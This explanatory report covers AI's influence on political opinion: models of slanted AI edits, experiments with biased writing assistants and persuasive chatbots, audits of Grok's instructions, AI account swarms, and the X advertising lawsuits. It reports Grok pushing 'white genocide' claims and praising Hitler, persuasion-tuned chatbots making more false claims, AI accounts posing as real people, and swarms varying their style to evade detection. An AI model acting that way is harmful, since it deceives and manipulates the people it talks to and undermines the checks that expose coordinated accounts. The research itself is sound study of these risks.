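The AI's text also moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own text did. This advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had changed readers' impression of the writer most, and it disappeared where the AI had changed that impression least. The writers used models from mid-2025, so the size of these effects may differ with today's models.

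This experiment measured exaggeration, whereas Tsirtsis and colleagues measured a tilt towards one side. If an AI makes people on both sides sound more extreme, the two camps look further apart, but the average opinion in the posts moves only if the AI favours one side.

### How a small edit could move a whole network

To estimate what a tilt could do over time, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model of opinion that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person's opinion is a number between 0 and 1. In every round, people mix the opinion they started with and the opinions they see around them:

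xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) × Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t)

- xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and xᵢ(0) is the opinion that person started with.
- λᵢ (lambda) is the person's stubbornness, the weight they give to their first opinion.
- Wᵢⱼ is the share of person i's attention that goes to person j. Each person's shares add up to 1, and Σⱼ means adding up over everybody that person i reads.
- yⱼ(t) is person j's opinion as it appears to others.

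Without AI, yⱼ is simply person j's opinion. With AI, in the simplest version of the model, it is

yⱼ = m xⱼ + (1 − m) ν

Here ν (nu) is the AI's neutral point, the opinion it leaves unchanged. The number m is the share of the original opinion that remains after the edit, so 1 − m is how strongly the AI pulls the opinion towards ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and whose opinion never changes.

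Suppose everybody starts at 0.5, exactly undecided. The AI's neutral point is 0.8, m is 0.9 and λ is 0.1. In the first round the AI edits each post from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53, a change of 0.03 that few writers would notice. Readers then move to 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.53 = 0.527. In the second round people write from 0.527, the AI raises their posts to 0.554, and opinions reach 0.549. The steps get smaller each time, and the total shift approaches

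(1 − m)(1 − λ)(ν − 0.5) / (1 − m(1 − λ)) = (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.14

The group therefore settles at about 0.64, although no single edit ever moved a post by more than 0.03. The result depends heavily on how stubborn people are:

| Stubbornness (λ) | Final shift | Shift as a multiple of the first edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 4.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.4 |

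With these settings, the network amplifies the edit only if λ is below about 0.47. Above that, people stick to their initial opinions so strongly that the group's opinion shifts less than the posts did.

If people start with different opinions, the same formula gives the shift in the average opinion, with the average starting opinion in place of 0.5. The formula then holds only if everyone is equally stubborn and each person influences others as much in total as others influence them. Networks with celebrities don't meet the second condition.

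In the model, the effect is also reversible. If the AI disappeared, opinions in the example would drift back to 0.5, because people's first opinions never change. On X, by contrast, the algorithm seems to have had lasting effects through the accounts people followed while using it.

### Simulated networks and real people

Tsirtsis and colleagues next simulated the process on real networks, including one of about 81,000 Twitter users and 1.8 million follower links. They replaced the simple pull towards ν with the changes they had measured when gemma-3-12b-it edited posts. In the main simulations, 40% of users initially leaned in favour of the topic and 60% against, the average stubbornness was 0.3, and a fixed share of users let the AI edit every post.

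On abortion, the average opinion stayed negative without AI and became more favourable as more people used it. The researchers then kept AI use at 60% and varied the other settings. The average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the average change from a single edit. The shift was largest when people weren't stubborn, and when the two sides were almost equal and the AI favoured the smaller one. Even a shift of that multiple can be small in absolute terms, since nine times a change of 0.003 is under 0.03.

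Several of the model's assumptions probably exaggerate the effect. One is that everyone uses the same AI. If only 10% of people in the worked example used it, spread evenly through the network, the group would move by about 0.025 instead of 0.14. At 60%, it would move by about 0.1.

The model also assumes that no one corrects the AI. Röttger and colleagues' results suggest this is nearly true for paid participants, who rarely edited the AI's text. The researchers point out that people might check more carefully when their job or reputation depends on the text.

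Treating an opinion as one number is a bigger simplification. Someone may support abortion in the first months of pregnancy and oppose it later, and an edit that removes the condition changes the opinion in a way that doesn't fit neatly on a scale. The model also assumes that people give an opponent's post as much weight as a friend's if they read both with the same attention. Real readers may dismiss the opponent's post, or any post that sounds like a chatbot wrote it.

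The model's result depends most on how stubborn people are. With λ at 0.1, other people's opinions count nine times as much as a person's own starting opinion. In the American feed experiments, changing people's feeds for weeks or months moved their attitudes by about 0.12 standard deviations or by too little to detect, which suggests that people are more stubborn than this setting implies. The comparison is loose, because those experiments changed which posts people saw and a round in the model has no set length. Earlier researchers have tested the underlying model on groups of people, but not with an AI editing the messages. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that a large study of users on a real platform is still needed.

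### Writing with a slanted assistant

In the model, the AI changes what readers see but does not change the writer's opinion. Experiments with slanted writing assistants suggest that the writer's opinion changes too.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online discussion about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is either good or bad for society.

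People with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good, and people with the critical one were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. They hadn't just accepted everything the assistants suggested, since they wrote 63% of their sentences without help. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35% of the control group. The shift was about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. Most people didn't notice the slant. The suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed.

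The researchers chose a subject that few people have fixed views on. A later study with some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, used more divisive subjects. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, which had a total of 2,582 participants. In one, people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect.

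In the other experiment, the researchers measured opinions weeks in advance. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, votes for convicted criminals, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their views moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's didn't. Telling people that the assistant was biased, before or after they wrote, made no difference. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*).

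It isn't clear why writing with the assistant has this effect. People might adjust their views to fit what they have written, or infer their views from it. The assistant's arguments might also come to mind more easily afterwards. In the experiment on school tests, even the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the assistant's position, which fits that last explanation best. Interviews and observations in *Reactive Writers* (2026) also point to that explanation. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant's suggestions determined which ideas they considered. This resembles agenda setting by the news media.

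The experiments measured opinions only shortly after the writing, so the shift may fade, or it may build up in people who use such a tool every day. The assistants were far more one-sided than ordinary ones. Judges found that 86% of the complete sentences suggested by the 2023 assistant took the intended side. A typical email program would presumably have less effect. But a line or two of hidden instructions was enough to slant the assistant that much, and any company that runs a writing tool could add such instructions.

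### Grok's explanations of posts about abortion

Tsirtsis and colleagues looked for an effect of such instructions in a real product, X's "Explain this post" button. When a user presses it, Grok gives short bullet points of background on another person's post. X has published the feature's instructions, so the team could run them through Grok themselves.

They chose 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, all from different accounts, and had Grok explain each post five times, making three points each time. Another language model, gpt-5.4, sorted the 1,170 points by the side they supported. When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's points backed it and 10% opposed it. When a post opposed abortion rights, more than half backed it and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated measurements, Grok was about 24 percentage points more likely to back a post opposing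 abortion rights than one supporting them, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 38 points.

That gap alone could reflect differences between the two sets of posts, so the researchers removed X's four guidelines for a good answer one at a time and ran the same posts again. Only one significantly increased the bias, the instruction to "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang for bold and unconcerned with approval.) This instruction added about 20 points to the gap, and without it the remaining bias was too small to distinguish from chance.

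The line doesn't mention abortion, and it includes an instruction to be objective. Grok may treat support for abortion rights as the mainstream narrative, and the line would then tilt its answers on abortion without anyone at X having planned it. The same line could tilt its answers on other subjects in other directions.

The posts date from 2016 and cover one subject, and the team didn't measure whether the explanations changed any reader's mind. But the audit does show that one sentence can slant what people read about other people's posts. According to Wachter and colleagues, European law does not yet directly address this kind of influence.

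### Changing Grok's instructions

Grok's separate instructions for answering users' questions have also changed several times, and its political answers have changed with them. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about how often HBO had changed its name. When a user asked why, Grok replied that its creators had told it to, SpaceDaily reported. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence, but xAI then confirmed that somebody had changed the instructions. The company called this an "unauthorized modification" that had got round its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). IT-Online reported that xAI responded by publishing Grok's instructions, and Tsirtsis and colleagues later used the published text in their audit.

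Other changes followed complaints from Musk. In June 2025 he objected when Grok answered that right-wing violence in the United States tended to be deadlier. He accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. According to Fortune (2025), xAI told Grok in early July to assume that some information from the media is biased and not to avoid politically incorrect answers. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes another case, in which Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns.

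The *New York Times* tested how much the instructions mattered by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the instructions xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that under the May instructions, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, and that under those of 6 July it named the left. By 11 July, more than half of its answers had moved to the right, mostly on the economy and the role of government. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that about a third had moved to the left, mainly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

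On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said it had been too compliant with users' requests. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI later apologised and blamed an update that had accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours. To find the cause, xAI's engineers tested the instructions piece by piece, much as Tsirtsis and colleagues later did in their audit. They traced the problem to lines telling Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to be engaging. When users posted extremist material, Grok copied it. The Decoder instead links the episode to the new instruction to be politically incorrect. On either account, a few words about style had a large political effect that xAI says it didn't want.

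In early 2026, Musk and xAI promoted a new model, Grok 4.20, as the only "non-woke" AI. Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* describes screenshots Musk shared in which Grok gave a flat "No" when asked whether Donald Trump is racist, while ChatGPT and Claude declined to give a yes or no. Musk chose those examples, so they can't show how Grok answers in general. Because the model was new, its answers may reflect changes in training as well as in its instructions. Outsiders can test the effect of a published instruction by removing it, but they can't do that with a slant trained into the model.

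## Chatbots that argue and networks of AI accounts

Slanted writing assistants and explanations can influence people who haven't asked for an argument, but a chatbot can also argue openly and answer each objection as the person types it. In large experiments since late 2024, chatbots told to argue for a political position have moved people about 9 to 13 points towards it on a 100-point scale. Recent models did better than campaign advertisements and expert debaters. Five to ten months later, however, only about 2 points of the shift remained. All the participants had been paid to take part.

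AI can also run many accounts that pose as independent citizens, but there is much less evidence that this changes opinions.

### Three experiments with 77,000 people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100 and explained the rating. The treatment group then exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model instructed to persuade them of a set position, and rated the statement again. A control group had no such conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

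The average effect was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. A 9-point shift often leaves people on the same side, since someone who moves from 30 to 39 still disagrees. Participants could stop after two rounds and keep their fee, but on average they stayed for seven rounds and nine minutes.

Talking with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 shifted people's opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

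### What made some chatbots more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues compared four ways of making a chatbot more persuasive.

| Method | What it means | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Ten times as much computation in pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from text | 1.6 points |
| Post-training | Further training or tuning after that stage, here aimed at persuasion | Up to 51% |
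| Prompting | Written instructions to the finished model, here to rely on facts and evidence | 27%, or about 2.3 points |
| Personalization | Information about the person the model is talking to | 0.4 points |

The most effective post-training method used a second model, called a reward model. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A group that can't afford a leading model could therefore build a highly persuasive chatbot. The method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models, possibly because their draft replies were too similar for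 the choice to matter much.

Companies' ordinary post-training also made a difference. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same scale, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted from their results that a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points.

The researchers tested eight sets of instructions. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, and one told to provide facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Two techniques that political campaigners use did worse than the basic instruction: presenting the argument in terms of the listener's own moral values, and drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing.

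Personalization has caused the most public worry, since it suggests that software could target each voter's weak spots. The researchers gave some models the person's starting opinion and reasons, and gave others details such as age, education and party as well. None of these versions gained as much as 1 point. Any chatbot gets some information about a person from what they type, so a profile may add little.

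### More claims, more of them wrong

The persuasive models all made many factual claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions they tested.

They used one language model to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations and another, with web access, to rate the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. Professional fact-checkers rated a sample, and their scores correlated closely with the second model's (0.84). About 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

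Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model also made the Llama models slightly less accurate.

To estimate an upper limit on persuasion, the researchers selected the 500 conversations that their software predicted would be most persuasive. These shifted people's views by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at first. The chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in an average conversation. That works out to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

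The inaccurate claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of good ones.

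A chatbot can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Among models given identical post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. But a campaign that tunes one only for persuasion has no reason to check whether the chatbot's accuracy drops.

### Voters in three countries

Rand and other researchers also tested chatbots on real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). Each participant talked with a chatbot that argued for one of two leading candidates. In the United States, they exchanged three rounds of messages, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025). Participants then rated their preference between the candidates on a 100-point scale.

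| Election | Participants | Shift among voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Harris, about 2 towards Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

Reports differ on the size of the shift towards Trump. Polskie Radio, the Polish public broadcaster, quotes one of the researchers as saying it was 2.3 points, while 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* gives 1.51. Both report that the shift towards Harris was about four times as large as the effect of video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

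Chatbots had little effect on people who already supported the candidate the chatbot favored. They worked better when they discussed policies rather than a candidate's personality. Rand estimated that one in 10 respondents in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed their voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

The effect may have been smaller in the US presidential race because voters had probably made up their minds about Trump long before. In Massachusetts, where the chatbots discussed a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was more than 10 points. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect in the presidential experiment remained a month later.

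The chatbots had instructions to stick to facts, but in all three countries those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting their opponents. Vargiu and Nai attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know". Two opposing campaigns that gave the same model the same instructions could therefore mislead voters to different degrees without intending to.

### Newer models against advertisements and professionals

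Those experiments used models from early 2025 or earlier. Research on newer models has added to the evidence that AI can out-argue people, but has cast doubt on the idea that facts are always what persuades them.

Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, and colleagues had earlier found chatbots no more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and got a different result. Talking to a chatbot increased support by 20 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. A video of up to a minute arguing for the same policy increased it by 13.5 points. The chatbots also beat an advertisement against a higher minimum wage, but a technical fault had blanked out that video, so the researchers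 used an adjusted figure from their earlier study. The conversations also took longer than the videos, and the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words in each.

Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least. Instructions to use facts and evidence made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 did better without those instructions partly because it often urged people to act, for example by calling their representative. This link is only a correlation, and chatbots may make such appeals to people who are already being persuaded.

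*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, compared AI with 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, whose jobs involve talking strangers into supporting causes. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Participants in the conversations weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

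| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Expert debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They wrote longer messages afterwards, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The researchers found no individual who reliably beat the AI.

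The AI's advantage came from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. An AI writing short posts on a social network would presumably lose most of this advantage too, but still be about as persuasive as a champion debater.

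Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so the accuracy of what people hear depends heavily on which model a campaign chooses.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero.

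### From opinions to actions

Changing a rating in a survey takes almost no effort, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates. Chatbot conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in another.

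The chatbots that changed opinions most did not produce the most petition signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05) across 15 combinations of model and instructions. Facts and evidence were the most effective way to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already had.

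A group could therefore use chatbots to make a cause look more popular by getting its existing supporters to sign petitions. The added signatures would be real, even though opinion had hardly changed. Signing a petition is a small step, however, and the result may not carry over to voting.

### Why the effect on a country could be small

Outside a study, someone first has to get people to talk to the chatbot. The study participants were paid, but a voter who opens a message from a campaign's chatbot can close it after one line. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge in all three of their studies that such conversations may be hard to start elsewhere. Voters also hear from both sides, and many pay little attention to politics.

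Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that researchers have focused too much on how far a message moves each person and too little on how many people see it. A simple calculation supports this argument. If a campaign's chatbot holds one conversation with 5% of voters just before an election and moves each of them 13 points, average opinion shifts by 0.65 points. If the opposing campaign reaches 4% of voters with an equally good chatbot, the net shift is 0.13 points. If the first campaign had no rival but held its conversations months earlier, a shift of about 0.1 points would remain, based on the effect that remained in the 2026 follow-up.

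The American election experiment suggests a similar effect on votes. If one in 25 people changed their voting intention after a conversation with a chatbot, and chatbots reached 5% of voters, 0.2% of the electorate would change their intentions. Even if all of them switched from one candidate to the other, the gap would move by 0.4 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close election.

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect small effects for similar reasons and think fears about AI are likely to prove exaggerated. Brendan Nyhan led the experiment that demoted like-minded sources on Facebook, and Jennifer Pan co-wrote the studies of Chinese censorship. The group expects that most people will still consume little political news, and that AI will more often reinforce what they already read and do than change it. False stories were easy to make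 before AI, and most went unnoticed, so making them easier to produce may not change much.

Rand told Scientific American that the experiments contradict the common view that changing people's minds about politics is extremely difficult. The experiments don't address the argument about how many people a campaign can reach.

Hundreds of millions of people already choose to use a chatbot every week, some of them to ask about politics. A company that wanted to shift opinion could change the instructions of a chatbot that people already trust, as xAI has repeatedly done with Grok, instead of starting conversations with strangers. Rival messages would be less likely to cancel out if both sides got their information from the same product. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly point out that campaigns may all depend on a few companies that decide which positions their models will argue for.

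A chatbot answering an ordinary question argues much less forcefully than one instructed to persuade, so each conversation would probably have a smaller effect. Users might also learn to dismiss AI's arguments, though when researchers labelled messages as AI-generated, the messages were no less persuasive.

Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of many conversations add up. If each effect fades almost completely before the next conversation, the sceptics are probably right. If people who ask a slanted chatbot about politics every week keep some of each shift in opinion, the total effect could grow well beyond that of any single campaign.

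### Accounts that pose as citizens

Each chatbot in these experiments acted as a single speaker, but an operator could also use AI to run thousands of accounts, each with its own name and history, to make an opinion look more common than it is. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) calls such a network a malicious AI swarm. Twenty-two researchers and other experts, including the journalist Maria Ressa, wrote the paper.

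They define a swarm as a set of AI agents, meaning systems that act by themselves over many steps, that

- keep lasting identities and memories
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content
- adapt as people and platforms respond
- need little human oversight
- can operate on several platforms

Older networks of fake accounts tended to post the same message at the same times, which made them easier to find. Detection software looks for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence. AI agents that write in different styles, post at different times and remember earlier conversations could avoid this detection.

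A swarm of AI accounts could make a minority opinion look like the majority's, whereas flooding hides an unwelcome opinion among other material. If 40 of 100 people discussing a proposal support it, an operator who adds 50 supportive accounts raises visible support from 40% to 60%. The added accounts could also like one another's posts, which might lead the platform's feed algorithm to show those posts to more people.

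Agreement is a good sign that something is true only if the people who agree made up their minds separately. Suppose ten strangers each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and you have no other information. If all ten independently say yes, the odds that the answer is yes are about 58 to 1 (1.5 to the power of 10). If one person with the same 60% chance of being right controls all ten accounts, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. If that person would say yes whatever the truth was, the posts are no evidence at all. Readers who can't tell that one person controls the accounts will treat the last two cases like the first.

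Swarms could also put pressure on critics. Schroeder and colleagues describe thousands of fake accounts sending abuse to a journalist or politician and adapting it to the target's replies. The target might withdraw from public life before anyone established that the attack was coordinated. A platform overrun by fake accounts might also give more weight to follower counts and verification badges, which would favor people who are already famous over ordinary users.

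The defences have drawbacks. Platforms could ask users to prove that they are human, but millions of people lack identity documents, and dissidents and whistleblowers often depend on anonymity. Schroeder and colleagues prefer methods that verify people without revealing their names, combined with constant monitoring for coordinated behaviour. They acknowledge that attackers would adapt to both. Monitoring could also flag genuine protest movements, which produce sudden bursts of similar posts too.

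### What fake accounts have done so far

Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as possibilities and don't describe any real campaign that had all the features of a swarm. In the best-studied earlier campaign, people working for Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 US presidential election. Just 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's posts, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout might not capture. They think AI could remove some of the agency's limits, such as the cost of staff and the time needed to test new messages.

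Campaigns since then have used AI for parts of the work. Fabricated videos or audio appeared during the 2024 elections in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. SEE Check, a fact-checking site, reports that Russian and other state-backed operations use AI to translate propaganda and write it faster. Coordinated accounts were also an issue in Romania's 2024 presidential election, which the constitutional court annulled. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that political campaigns and covert operations have begun using AI to hold text conversations with voters and others.

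The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, seems to be written mainly for machines. It copies the same articles across hundreds of sites that are awkward to use and get few human visitors. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the operators want the articles to end up in the training data of language models, so that chatbots will repeat their claims. If that works, the network could influence people who have never visited its sites.

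Researchers have studied other parts of the threat only in simulations. In a 2024 simulation that Schroeder and colleagues cite, fake accounts on a copy of a real social network spread poor-quality content most effectively by getting members of a community to follow them. Another study found that groups of AI agents can develop shared habits without central direction, and that a small, determined minority can change those habits. Neither study measured whether real people changed their minds.

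In the closest thing to a field test, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts in ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some of the accounts invented personal histories, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. A draft of the results reported that the AI's comments changed people's minds several times as often as human ones did. After the forum's moderators made the experiment public in 2025 and users protested, the researchers decided not to publish. Even if the draft's figures are accurate, they measure the effect of individual comments on people who had asked to hear counterarguments, so they don't show how a false majority would affect the opinions of people who weren't looking for a debate.

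## Economic pressure in the dispute between X, its advertisers and Media Matters

Financial pressure can force critics to stop publishing even if no one removes their posts. Since 2022, X and some of its critics have accused each other of using such pressure to control speech. X says advertisers left together to force it to restrict what users could post. Media Matters for America, a left-leaning non-profit that monitors conservative media, says X and its political allies used lawsuits and investigations to punish it for its reporting. Courts have mostly ruled against X and the officials who investigated Media Matters. Even so, an advertising body closed two days after X sued, and Media Matters spent about $15 million on lawyers in 20 months.

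### Advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts

Advertisers began leaving Twitter soon after Musk bought it in October 2022 and cut the staff who removed hate speech. By July 2023, its advertising revenue was reportedly half what it had been a year earlier, according to Media Matters for America's *Plaintiff's Memorandum in Support of Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), a court brief.

On 16 November 2023, Media Matters published an article by its reporter Eric Hananoki with screenshots showing advertisements from companies such as Apple, IBM and Oracle next to pro-Nazi posts on X. Hananoki also reported that Musk had endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Two days later Musk promised "a thermonuclear lawsuit", and on 20 November X sued Media Matters and Hananoki in Texas.

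The article can't have caused the earlier fall in revenue. But Media Matters had been warning advertisers about Musk since 2022 and published at least 14 articles about Musk and X in 2023, so the dates alone don't show how much the group influenced advertisers.

Media Matters says Musk never disputed that the screenshots were real. X alleges that Media Matters "knowingly and maliciously" manufactured the pairings of advertisements with extremist posts and presented them as what ordinary users see, according to JNS's *Judge orders X to share deleted antisemitic posts with Media Matters*. Musk said the group chose to follow extremist accounts until a rare pairing appeared. Both claims could be true. A screenshot proves that X's software could put an IBM advertisement beside such a post, but only an audit of many accounts could show how often it did.

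### The suit that closed GARM

The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade body, launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019. GARM developed common standards for "brand safety", or keeping advertisements away from harmful material. In July 2024, the Republican-led judiciary committee of the US House of Representatives accused GARM of organising companies to cut off the income of platforms, podcasts and news outlets it disliked.

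X sued the WFA and several advertisers on 6 August 2024, accusing them of an illegal boycott that had cost it billions of dollars. On 8 August the WFA said GARM would stop work because it couldn't afford to fight the case, as Webster (2024) reported in Fortune. X later added Lego, Nestlé, Shell and others as defendants, according to MPR News' *Elon Musk's X sues Lego, Nestlé and more brands* (2025).

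Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit on 26 March 2026, more than 19 months after GARM had closed. American antitrust law protects competition, so X had to show an "antitrust injury", a harm that comes from weakened competition. MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* reports that Boyle found none because X hadn't alleged that the boycott was meant to help a rival network corner the market, or that the advertisers had tried to stop anyone else from buying space on X. Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that defended Tyson Foods, quotes Boyle as saying that the only harm X had asserted was that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X."

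Boyle barred X from bringing its claims again, except those against the Danish energy company Ørsted and some companies' foreign branches, over which the Texas court had no authority.

X appealed, then settled with the WFA on 29 July 2026. Neither side disclosed the full terms, but the WFA promised not to revive GARM or start anything similar. The WFA had closed GARM because of the cost of going to court, and it gave the group up for good even though it had won in court.

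Reports differ on what remains of the case. Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026) says X has dismissed its claims, but TechSpot's *X settles with advertising group after accusing it of coordinating a boycott* (2026) says the appeal continues against the other companies. In August, a law professor filed a brief supporting X's appeal, which fits TechSpot's account better.

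Social Media Today's *FTC settles lawsuit over alleged X ad boycott* argues that X probably gained financially overall because the threat of a lawsuit scared several chief executives into buying advertisements again. The article gives no figures for the regained revenue or X's legal costs. X told the court that several GARM members had settled with it during the suit.

### The argument that advertisers were the censors

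X's side of the dispute merits consideration regardless of how the lawsuit ended. A company that stops advertising because it dislikes a platform is making an ordinary customer's choice, but a group of the world's largest advertisers that agrees to leave together has more power than any of them has alone. It can use that power to demand stricter rules about what millions of users may post. Such a boycott is economic pressure whether or not it is legal.

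In *Plaintiff X Corporation's Response to Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss* (2025), X alleged that companies joined GARM on the understanding that they would all limit or stop advertising on platforms that broke its standards, and that the WFA boasted of cutting Twitter's revenue by 80%. X's most direct evidence is an email in which Ørsted told GARM that it had "stopped all paid advertisement" on Twitter "[b]ased on your recommendations."

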